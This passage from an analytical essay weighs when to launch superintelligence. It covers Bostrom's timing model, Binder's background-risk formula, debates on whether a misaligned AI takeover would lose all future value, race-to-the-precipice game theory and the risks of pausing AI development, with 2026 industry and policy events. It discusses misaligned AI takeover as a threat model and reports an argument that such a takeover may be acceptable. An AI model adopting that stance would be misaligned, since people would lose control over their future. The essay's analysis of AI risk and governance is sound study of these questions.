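Jan Kulveit's more basic objection, made in the comments, is that a count of healthy years leaves out people's desire for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. In his view, the operation Bostrom describes ignores the patient's wishes.

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a few seats in a "moral parliament", where each plausible moral view is given some weight, and that it's useful to know what it implies. He argues in the paper that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He accepts that people don't want the world to end, and says this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise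 the risk of extinction.

Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live another 1,008 years. Every wait in Bostrom's original table grew by at least four years.

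In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström responds more angrily. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the question crazy. He expects Bostrom to disown the conclusions by saying they are only what one moral view implies, but says a philosopher is still responsible for choosing which view to work out first while companies are racing to build advanced AI.

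Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but a company could launch superintelligence without the permission of the eight billion people it would affect. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had told Kulveit that his analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it, just as a patient can use a doctor's estimate of the odds. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it leaves open who gets to make the choice. Delay raises a consent problem too, because a majority of healthy people could vote to wait ten years, and their decision would also bind people who expect to die within five.

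## What changes if future generations count?

Bostrom's eight-month wait is best for people alive today. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist one day, the best wait can be decades long. Bostrom himself made the original case for putting safety before speed, more than 20 years before his paper on timing.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent reason for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible to settle space quickly. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated people, the figure is about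 10²⁹.

Bostrom concludes instead that a utilitarian should worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, long before worrying about how fast technology advances. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or delay technology by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years at a steady level, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is worth at least as much as avoiding that delay.

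The argument also works over periods much shorter than a billion years. A typical species lasts about a million years, and over that period a cut in risk of one percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years. But the argument holds only if future lives are worth living and their value adds up, so that a happy life counts for no less because many other people are happy too. Welfare in the distant future must also count about as much as welfare now. Bostrom says his conclusion survives "some degree" of discounting, but the discount rate has to be tiny. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, a delay of one or two years would cancel out the one-point cut in risk.

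The philosopher Toby Ord rejects that kind of discounting. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he cites evidence that people don't prefer earlier benefits to later ones when the benefits go to someone else, and he argues that people's interests matter equally whenever they live.

Ord also calculates the value of bringing all progress forward by a year. If something outside human control will end humanity on a fixed date, such as the sun burning out, people skip a year at today's level and get an extra year at the final level. The net gain is v₁ − v₀, where v₀ is the value of a year now and v₁ is the value of a year at the end. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps through an invention that always destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year earlier. People then lose a year at today's level, worth v₀, and get nothing in return. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing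 Progress* (2024), where Ord presents the argument without most of the mathematics, compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

If a year is worth 1 today and 100 at the end of humanity's time, moving progress forward by a year is worth either +99 or −1, depending on how humanity ends. Neither figure depends on how long humanity lasts, but the value of reducing existential risk does. If the future would hold a billion years worth 100 each, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a billion. Ord, who calls himself an advocate for progress, doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, but he complains that people who praise faster progress hardly ever ask.

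### If waiting is dangerous too

Bostrom reaches ten million years by assuming that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of superintelligence that drops this assumption. In it, humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time. A successful launch secures a good future forever, and a failed one kills everyone. The only aim is to make the good future as likely as possible.

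Call the yearly background risk of extinction b. As in Bostrom's model, the launch risk p falls at a rate λ as safety work continues. The chance of surviving both the wait of t years and the launch is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p).

Another year of work makes the launch safer by about λp. It also adds a risk b of losing the 1 − p chance of success that humanity already had. Waiting stops paying when λp = b(1 − p), which gives

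p* = b/(λ + b).

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching AI falls by 10% a year, which makes λ about 0.105. Humanity should then launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 96%. Most of that gain comes in the first ten years, when the chance reaches 92%.

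This formula is nearly the same as the one for people alive today, with human extinction in place of an individual's death. Setting b to 2.5%, the yearly death rate in Bostrom's basic model, gives a p* of 19.2%, close to his 18.6%. The answers of eight months and 29 years are so far apart because, on these figures, a person is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to go extinct.

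All these inputs are illustrative, and a higher background risk shortens the wait a lot:

| Background risk per year | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait from 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| 2% | 16% | 2.1 years |

Humanity should launch superintelligence at once if the background risk is above about 2.6% a year. If that risk never falls towards zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous superintelligence is, because something else would otherwise destroy humanity sooner or later.

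The unknown rate of safety progress matters just as much. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and the background risk is 0.1%, the best wait is 79 years when safety progress is 1% a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes a much higher rate from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, the danger from a given AI system would halve every 2.9 months. At that rate, the best wait from the same starting risk would be a little over two years. Gan, an economist, stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and that existing AI systems stay in use during a pause, so any danger they pose continues. In Binder's model, that danger would be part of the background risk, b.

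Binder's formula also shows that launching advanced AI can be in one actor's interest but not in humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its own country at 1%. It would then be willing to launch once the risk from AI fell to 8.7%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 0.9%. Suppose the risk from AI is 12% and researchers publish a safety technique that lowers it to 8%. The government now launches, exposing humanity to an 8% risk that waiting could have reduced to under 1%. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques could sometimes make a catastrophe more likely.

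### Can AI protect us from everything else?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds up estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and puts the background risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics, asteroids and similar dangers at about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the yearly background risk, so if these were the only other dangers, humanity could safely wait for centuries.

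Most of the risk comes from technologies that people haven't developed yet. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for various others. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people handle these technologies safely or prevent their misuse. If it comes before them, humanity has to survive only the risk from AI, instead of that risk and all the others.

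This is the best argument for speed on the impersonal view, but it's easy to overstate. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% risk is a little over 0.08% a year. A slower, more careful route to superintelligence would also end these dangers, so the fast route avoids only the risk during the delay. For a ten-year delay, that is less than one percentage point. If ten more years of safety work would lower the risk from AI by more than that, the delay makes humanity safer overall.

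AI also deserves credit only for protection that safer methods couldn't provide. Vaccines, early detection of new diseases and checks on who can order synthetic DNA reduce the danger of engineered pandemics, and none of them requires superintelligence. If measures like these halved the background risk in the example from 0.1% to 0.05%, the best wait would grow from 29 years to almost 36. McAleese recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, but admits that the necessary cooperation may be hard to achieve.

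The background risk may not stay constant, though. If AI as capable as human experts makes it much easier to design a pathogen, the risk could be far above 0.1% a year during the decade when people are waiting. The same systems could help design vaccines, but an attacker might need only one success. Someone who expects attackers to have the advantage has a good reason to want a shorter wait.

### Moving quickly through a dangerous period

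In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general case for speed. They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If some stage of technology is dangerous, moving through it faster means spending less time in danger. For example, a risk of 0.5% a year adds up to an 18% chance of catastrophe over 40 years, but less than 10% over 20. Stopping halfway would be worst, since the danger would continue until it destroyed everyone. Even going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

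They also expect people to pay more for safety as they get richer, as in Jones's models. Risk could therefore rise as dangerous technologies appear, then fall as people become willing to control them. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have proposed similar ones for inequality and pollution. Growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

But these results concern the risk of being at a certain level of technology, and launching superintelligence is mostly a risk of reaching a new level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this case separately. Speed doesn't change the total risk if each invention is equally risky at any pace, but it can increase the total if rushing makes each invention riskier. Binder's model fits the second case, because an extra year of work makes the launch safer. The two economists say that the effect of speed is ambiguous here, and that their paper is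 not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high" (abstract, December 2025 version). You could accept this main finding and still want to delay superintelligence. The finding is about technology in general, and a world that delays one invention can go on developing vaccines, clean energy and safer kinds of AI.

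The hope that wealth will bring safety is also doubtful. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the 2024 paper, Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. That describes the race to build AI rather well. According to Harris's *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad complained that the early version blamed consumption for the risk, when the worst dangers seem to come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the risk directly, and the authors think this answers Thorstad. It doesn't answer Shulman's objection, because they still assume that a sensible planner sets safety policy.

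A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested a third option, leaving growth alone and spending a larger share of resources on safety. He also doubted that the argument for faster growth works if the risk at its peak is high enough, and gave advanced AI as an example. If the most dangerous stage is very likely to kill everyone, getting through it quickly helps little, and it makes more sense to reduce the danger before reaching it.

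### Would a takeover by AI lose everything?

Bostrom, Binder and McAleese all count a disastrous launch as the loss of nearly all future value, as do many others who write about the long-term future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), for example, lists misaligned AI takeover alongside extinction as a cause of "roughly zero-value futures".

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks the usual case for delaying AI is mistaken because it depends on a preference for the human species, which isn't a utilitarian reason. An asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would leave no civilisation, but AI systems that killed or disempowered everyone would still exist, and they might spread through the galaxy and have lives of their own. A utilitarian who counts all welfare equally has no reason to care whether the beings who enjoy it are made of cells or silicon. Barnett compares an AI takeover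 to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next.

He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people who die in it. But that is a concern about people alive today, and he thinks their interests favour speed as long as the risk is fairly low, for example below 15%. This conclusion is too hasty because he leaves out how much safer AI might become. At actual death rates, and with safety improving by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people alive today is when the risk has fallen to about 6%.

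Barnett admits that a utilitarian could still argue for delay. AI systems might not be conscious, in which case there might be nobody to enjoy the civilisation they build. They might cause immense suffering, or care less than humans do about anyone's welfare. He complains that people who favour delay seldom defend these claims, and that many of them think AI systems probably will be conscious.

One commenter replied that it's a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that Barnett couldn't establish it by calling the other side speciesist. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical. An AI civilisation could be much worse or much better than ours, so nobody should assume either. Another commenter said that people care about many things besides pleasant experiences, that AI systems probably won't care about the same things, and that the universe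 would therefore be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whose values "our" referred to, since humans disagree with one another too. A few people readily say they simply value humanity's survival. That is a respectable view, but those who hold it concede Barnett's point that their reason isn't utilitarian.

How much does the disagreement affect the best time to launch? Suppose a future under misaligned AI is worth a fraction v of a good one, while the other kinds of extinction are still worth nothing. The launch threshold in Binder's model is then divided by 1 − v. With a background risk of 0.1%, safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 20%, the best waits are:

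| Value of a future under misaligned AI, compared with a good one | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | 1.9% | 22 years |
| 90% | 9.4% | 7.2 years |
| 96% or more | 20% or higher | None |

An AI civilisation has to be almost as good as the alternative before a utilitarian should stop favouring delay. Barnett's symmetry argument would satisfy this condition, because if v, the AI civilisation's value as a percentage of the alternative's, is as likely to be far above 100% as far below, its average could be around 100%.

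But Barnett compares a future of AI systems with a future of humans, and a careful route could lead to a future that includes both. If digital minds can have wonderful lives, people who keep control can decide to create them after finding out whether they are conscious and what makes their lives go well. A takeover would settle these questions by accident, and probably permanently. For v to average 100%, goals that developers produced by mistake would have to lead to as much welfare as the choices of people who had time to think and could include AI systems in their plans. Barnett might reply that people will choose badly, and they may, but at least some people care about the welfare of other beings and would try to promote it. Nobody has given a reason to expect the same of an AI whose goals went wrong.

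### Is the future as good as people hope?

The astronomical numbers also depend on humanity lasting a very long time once the danger from AI has passed. According to Harris, Thorstad argues that efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe are worth more in a fairly safe world than in a dangerous one, the reverse of what most people expect. Suppose every century from now on carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to complete about four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century would raise that to five. The extra century would be a great achievement, but the benefit would be astronomical only if later centuries were much safer than this one.

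People who expect superintelligence to end the other dangers can answer that a successful launch would itself make later centuries safe. If they are wrong, the best length of wait in Binder's model may not change much, since reducing the value of every surviving future by the same proportion leaves the formula unchanged. But future people's interests should then count for less against those of people who would die during the wait, because the two are much closer in size when a few centuries are at stake instead of a billion years.

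Even a very long future could be disappointing. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who care about the long term have concentrated too much on survival. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, estimate the value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

value = Surviving × Flourishing.

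Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future is on average if humanity avoids that loss. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the average surviving future is only 20% as good as the best one it could have had. If the best future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.2, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8.

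*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a truly great future is a narrow target, so a rich and safe civilisation could still miss out on much of the value it might have had. It could even be a moral catastrophe. For instance, free and prosperous humans might depend on billions of digital workers who can suffer but have no rights, and those humans might still call their society a utopia.

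Counting future generations makes the choice of route matter more, though it doesn't always favour the slower one. In the earlier example, the careful route raised the chance of survival from 90% to 98%. If it also gave people time to work out how to treat digital minds, its advantage would be larger. But if it required a world government that never gave up its power, and this made the average surviving future more than about 8% worse, the fast route would be better. Anyone who proposes a route on behalf of future generations therefore has to say how it affects both the chance of survival and the quality of the future if we survive.

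Some futures could be worse than extinction. Binder leaves them out of his model, and Bostrom assumed in his 2003 paper that a civilisation able to settle the galaxy could make its members' lives worth living. It probably could, but whoever controls it might not choose to. A dictator with permanent power, or a misaligned AI that runs vast numbers of conscious simulations for its own purposes, could create more suffering than there has ever been. Suppose extinction is worth 0, 90% of surviving futures are worth 1, and the other 10% contain so much suffering that they are worth −10. The average surviving future is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so making survival more likely makes the expected outcome worse.

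Hardly anyone wants to accept that conclusion. Instead of ceasing to care about survival, people who put a lot of weight on suffering should judge each route mainly by how likely it is to lead to a terrible future, because reducing that likelihood can make the average positive. If a different route cut the share of terrible futures from 10% to 5%, the average would rise from −0.1 to 0.45. A slower launch helps if the suffering would come from AI systems that nobody understood, but it could do harm if the power needed to enforce the delay ended up with someone cruel.

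## Can anyone actually choose a safer route?

The main objection to Grace's analogy is that nobody controls the speed of AI development the way a driver going 200mph controls the speed of a car. Several companies and at least two governments influence how fast it moves, and they all worry about what the others will do if they slow down. Two commenters on her post made versions of this objection.

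One commenter sees no equivalent of normal speed for AI development but thinks good policy might halve the risk. He expects any attempt at a pause to raise the chance that an organisation less responsible than today's leading companies builds superintelligence.

Another commenter replaced the car with an aeroplane, from which we have already jumped without a parachute. In this analogy, people who want to pause AI are proposing to get back on the plane, while the optimists hope to tie their shirts together into a sort of glider so that at least one person might survive. If that is our situation, comparing AI with no AI is pointless. But the analogy doesn't favour speed, because people in free fall would still want as much time as possible to tie the knots. It also makes AI progress look as unavoidable as falling, when AI advances only as long as people keep paying for data centres and training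 new models.

### What is best for everyone can be worse for each company

Suppose two companies are racing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 20% if the winner rushed and 5% if the winner took care. If only one company rushes, it always wins. Otherwise each has an even chance. Each company scores extinction at 0, survival after winning the race at 100 and survival after losing it at 60. These are one company's expected scores:

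| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 76 | 48 |
| Company rushes | 80 | 64 |

If both companies take care, for example, each has a 95% chance of surviving and an average score of 80 if it survives, so its expected score is 76. Each company scores more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 64, although both would have got 76 by taking care.

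Humanity as a whole has no stake in which company wins, so for humanity a 95% chance of survival is clearly better than 80%. But if only one company slows down, its rival wins by rushing and the chance of survival stays at 80%.

A government with authority over both companies can solve the problem by requiring both to take care. If the rival is in another country, though, the government faces the same problem the company did. If its own companies are ahead, it can make them use their lead to work on safety, as in Greenblatt's Plan B. Once the lead is gone, it has to persuade the other government to require care too, or let its own companies rush again.

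Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this kind of trap, a prisoner's dilemma. But small changes to the numbers turn it into what game theorists call an assurance game, in which a company wants to take care as long as its rival does too. If a company scores losing the race at 80 instead of 60, for example, it gets 85.5 when both take care and only 80 when it rushes alone. With the original scores, the dilemma also becomes an assurance game if the company thinks the risk from rushing is above 24%.

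If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs penalties, because a company would break it even if it trusted its rival completely. If they are in an assurance game, a company only needs proof that its rival is keeping its word. Company leaders who say they would slow down if everyone else did are describing an assurance game, but a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same thing.

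### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety n teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

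A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

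se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the least capable possible team to the most capable. The probabilities of disaster are then:

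| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These results are more useful for showing what raises or lowers risk than as forecasts, since real companies don't choose one level of safety for a single race. Risk rises with enmity between teams and usually with the number of teams, so it helps if teams merge or agree to share the benefits. A higher μ lowers the risk because skill then helps a team much more than cutting corners on safety does.

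In the model, information surprisingly makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. This seems to be a problem for Plan A, which would require companies to publish their research, but the teams in the model can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordinated teams could agree to be safer than they would be in a race, and each would then need to see what the others were doing. Openness might therefore be essential to ending the race, even though it might make an unregulated race more dangerous.

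Enmity between countries is harder to reduce than enmity between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many people share that view, and there are good reasons for it. But someone who holds it in its most extreme form (e = 1) would rather take a 1% chance of building a safe AI than let the other side succeed.

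Amodei agrees with Grace that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, and that how to build AI matters as well as whether to. He thinks competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the model's terms, some precautions would raise a team's score instead of lowering it. That is plausible for precautions that attract staff or customers, but less likely for one that delays a company by six months. The evidence is also Amodei's account of his own company, and he admits that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

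### Could or would?

People who say that everyone should slow down are talking about what humanity could do, while those who reply that others would build AI anyway are talking about what would happen. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these should determine what someone ought to do, often using the example of a lazy academic.

A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get mediocre comments and a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job at all. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't. Should she agree?

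Possibilists say yes, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists say no, because the student will be better off if she declines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original example to Holly Smith (1978). *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) uses a version of it to defend the actualist answer.

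Both answers have drawbacks. Possibilism implies that the professor should agree even if the student's life depends on comments she won't write. Possibilists reply that she ought to agree and write them, but that she ought to decline given that she won't write them. Actualism seems to excuse her too easily, since only her own laziness frees her from the job.

A similar problem arises when a company says it should get ahead so that it has time to stop at the dangerous point. A possibilist would consider whether the company could stop, and an actualist whether it would. Bostrom's advice to hurry to the harbour and then berth slowly has the same gap between what people could do and what they would do. The people in charge shouldn't hurry if they wouldn't slow down when they arrived.

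"Others would build it anyway" is a different kind of claim, because a company doesn't control its rivals. Possibilists ask only what an agent can do herself, so they too would let the company treat its rivals' behaviour as a given. The argument can be sound for one company deciding alone, but it fails as a defence of all the companies together, because if five companies each make it, each is predicting that the other four will act on the same excuse.

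Jackson and Pargetter separate how to judge an option from which options to consider. They say the second "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to" (quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, 2009). If you want to know whether humanity is handling AI sensibly, you should consider everything people could do together, and Grace's comparison is the right one. But if you want to know whether one company should stop training next Monday, you can only consider what that company can do, and a good answer to that question doesn't settle whether humanity is handling AI sensibly.

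The prediction that others would step in may also be only partly true. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, studied the same argument as it applies to jobs. Turning down a job changes more than who fills it, because your replacement leaves another job empty, someone else leaves a job to fill that one, and so on. If an excellent researcher refuses to work on AI, the field may end up with one fewer researcher, or a less able one. Similarly, if a leading company stopped, its rivals would hire many of its staff and buy its chips, but they would probably lose some time doing so.

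Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* argues that a person who does something bad is no less responsible because someone else would have done it. A company that thinks its rivals would be more reckless may have a reason to keep developing AI, but it can't blame them if its own system causes a disaster.

### How a pause could backfire

An actualist who wants a pause has to consider what would happen if it failed. Suppose the risk from the current route is 20%, a pause that holds would cut it to 5%, and one that collapses would raise it to 30%. Attempting a pause is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of holding. If a collapse would raise the risk to only 22%, a 12% chance is enough.

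*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so the list doesn't show that a pause would be a mistake. He also accepts that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research. But anyone who proposes a slowdown needs answers to the main items on the list.

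**A pause could move the work elsewhere.** Developers might continue in secret, or less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries might take over. If the pause exempts national security, the work could move to the armed forces, which are less open and more interested in destructive uses. People who favour a verified slowdown reply that inspectors could track down the chips, as they would under Plan A. This is a good answer if the United States and China both take part, but it doesn't help a country that pauses alone. Inspectors would also need access to military data centres, which may be the hardest thing for either government to accept.

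Participants in a slowdown may cheat, and Bostrom adds that even false accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Each side therefore needs a way to check on the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. This could work between American companies, but it is hard to imagine Chinese evaluators having such access to Anthropic, or American evaluators having it in a Chinese laboratory. Counting chips is a more realistic check between countries.

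**Unused chips and ideas pile up during a pause.** Researchers call this an overhang. If the computing power available for training doubled every year during a five-year pause, the first developer to start again could use 32 times as much as before. Better algorithms would add to the jump. AI might then advance more suddenly than if nobody had paused, and people would have no experience with the systems in between. After a long enough pause, someone might be able to run a superintelligence on a home computer.

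Plan A deals with this partly by raising the limit on AI capability in steps, so that people can get used to stronger systems and less progress is held back by the time the limit ends. Governments could also restrict chip production, algorithm research or both. But the more they restrict, the more people they have to watch, which worsens another danger Bostrom describes.

**Enforcement becomes oppressive.** A commenter in an online discussion of Plan A asked readers to imagine America's immigration agents being ordered to hunt for illegal data centres, with a bigger budget and joint exercises with Chinese police. He doubted they would try very hard to avoid raiding innocent people. Someone replied that an immigration agent's job is to detain people, whereas these agents could switch off the machines and send everyone home. That is true while dangerous training needs a building full of chips,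 but if it ever needs only a few machines, enforcement will mean searching homes and offices.

Another participant asked who would set the limit on AI capability, and what would stop them from keeping AI scarce to make themselves rich. Requiring two rival governments to agree on each change to the limit would make that harder, though they could still agree to share the profits.

**The pause comes too early.** If people see no benefit from an early pause, they may refuse to pause again when it matters. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying the dangers of later systems on those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for this research, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

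Companies could also agree in advance on what would make them stop. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous ones. A sceptic in the Plan A discussion suggested much later triggers. He promised to support an international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, put more than 20% of people out of work, or posed a much worse security threat than anything so far. He argued that people who expect AI to advance very fast should accept this, since they are sure that one of these triggers will be met. But they may expect that to happen too late, because a misaligned system could be close to taking control by the time unemployment reached 20%.

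Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The ban could end once those conditions were met, but opponents of lifting it could always say that the consensus wasn't broad enough.

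If a pause raised the chance of surviving superintelligence from 80% to 95%, it would be worthwhile unless it had more than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent. That limit is too strict because it counts a permanent ban as a total loss, when people living under one would still have ordinary lives. Having the agreement lapse every few years unless both governments renew it would make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also give the race regular opportunities to restart.

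### What happened in 2026

Bostrom also worried that AI companies would respond to calls for a pause by uniting to defend themselves and playing down the danger, but in 2026 their leaders did nearly the opposite.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, including Amodei's, on the day it appeared in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, but they did say that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The letter is good evidence that people inside the race recognise the problem, but weaker evidence that they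 would accept a solution, because signing it required very little of them.

On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. But rival companies can't simply agree to go slower. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts such deals.

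Politicians didn't rush to help. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". The companies were asking the government to coordinate them, but the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had just urged the companies to work together on pacing AI, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House, but it was voluntary. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that by late October Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability.

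The US government had already shown that it could keep a model from the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some executives who had supported President Trump's promise of deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Slowing the research is harder than delaying a release, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

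On 30 November the leaders tried again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Amodei set out his legislative proposals on the same day that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are meant to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models could not.

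Sacks has a point about costs, and a law could address it by covering only the few companies that train the most powerful models. The charge fits Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days less well, because that would hold back whoever is in front and give everyone else time to catch up. Still, Amodei is not a neutral adviser. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for the slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. These objections are good reasons to have somebody else write the rules, but they don't justify continuing to race.

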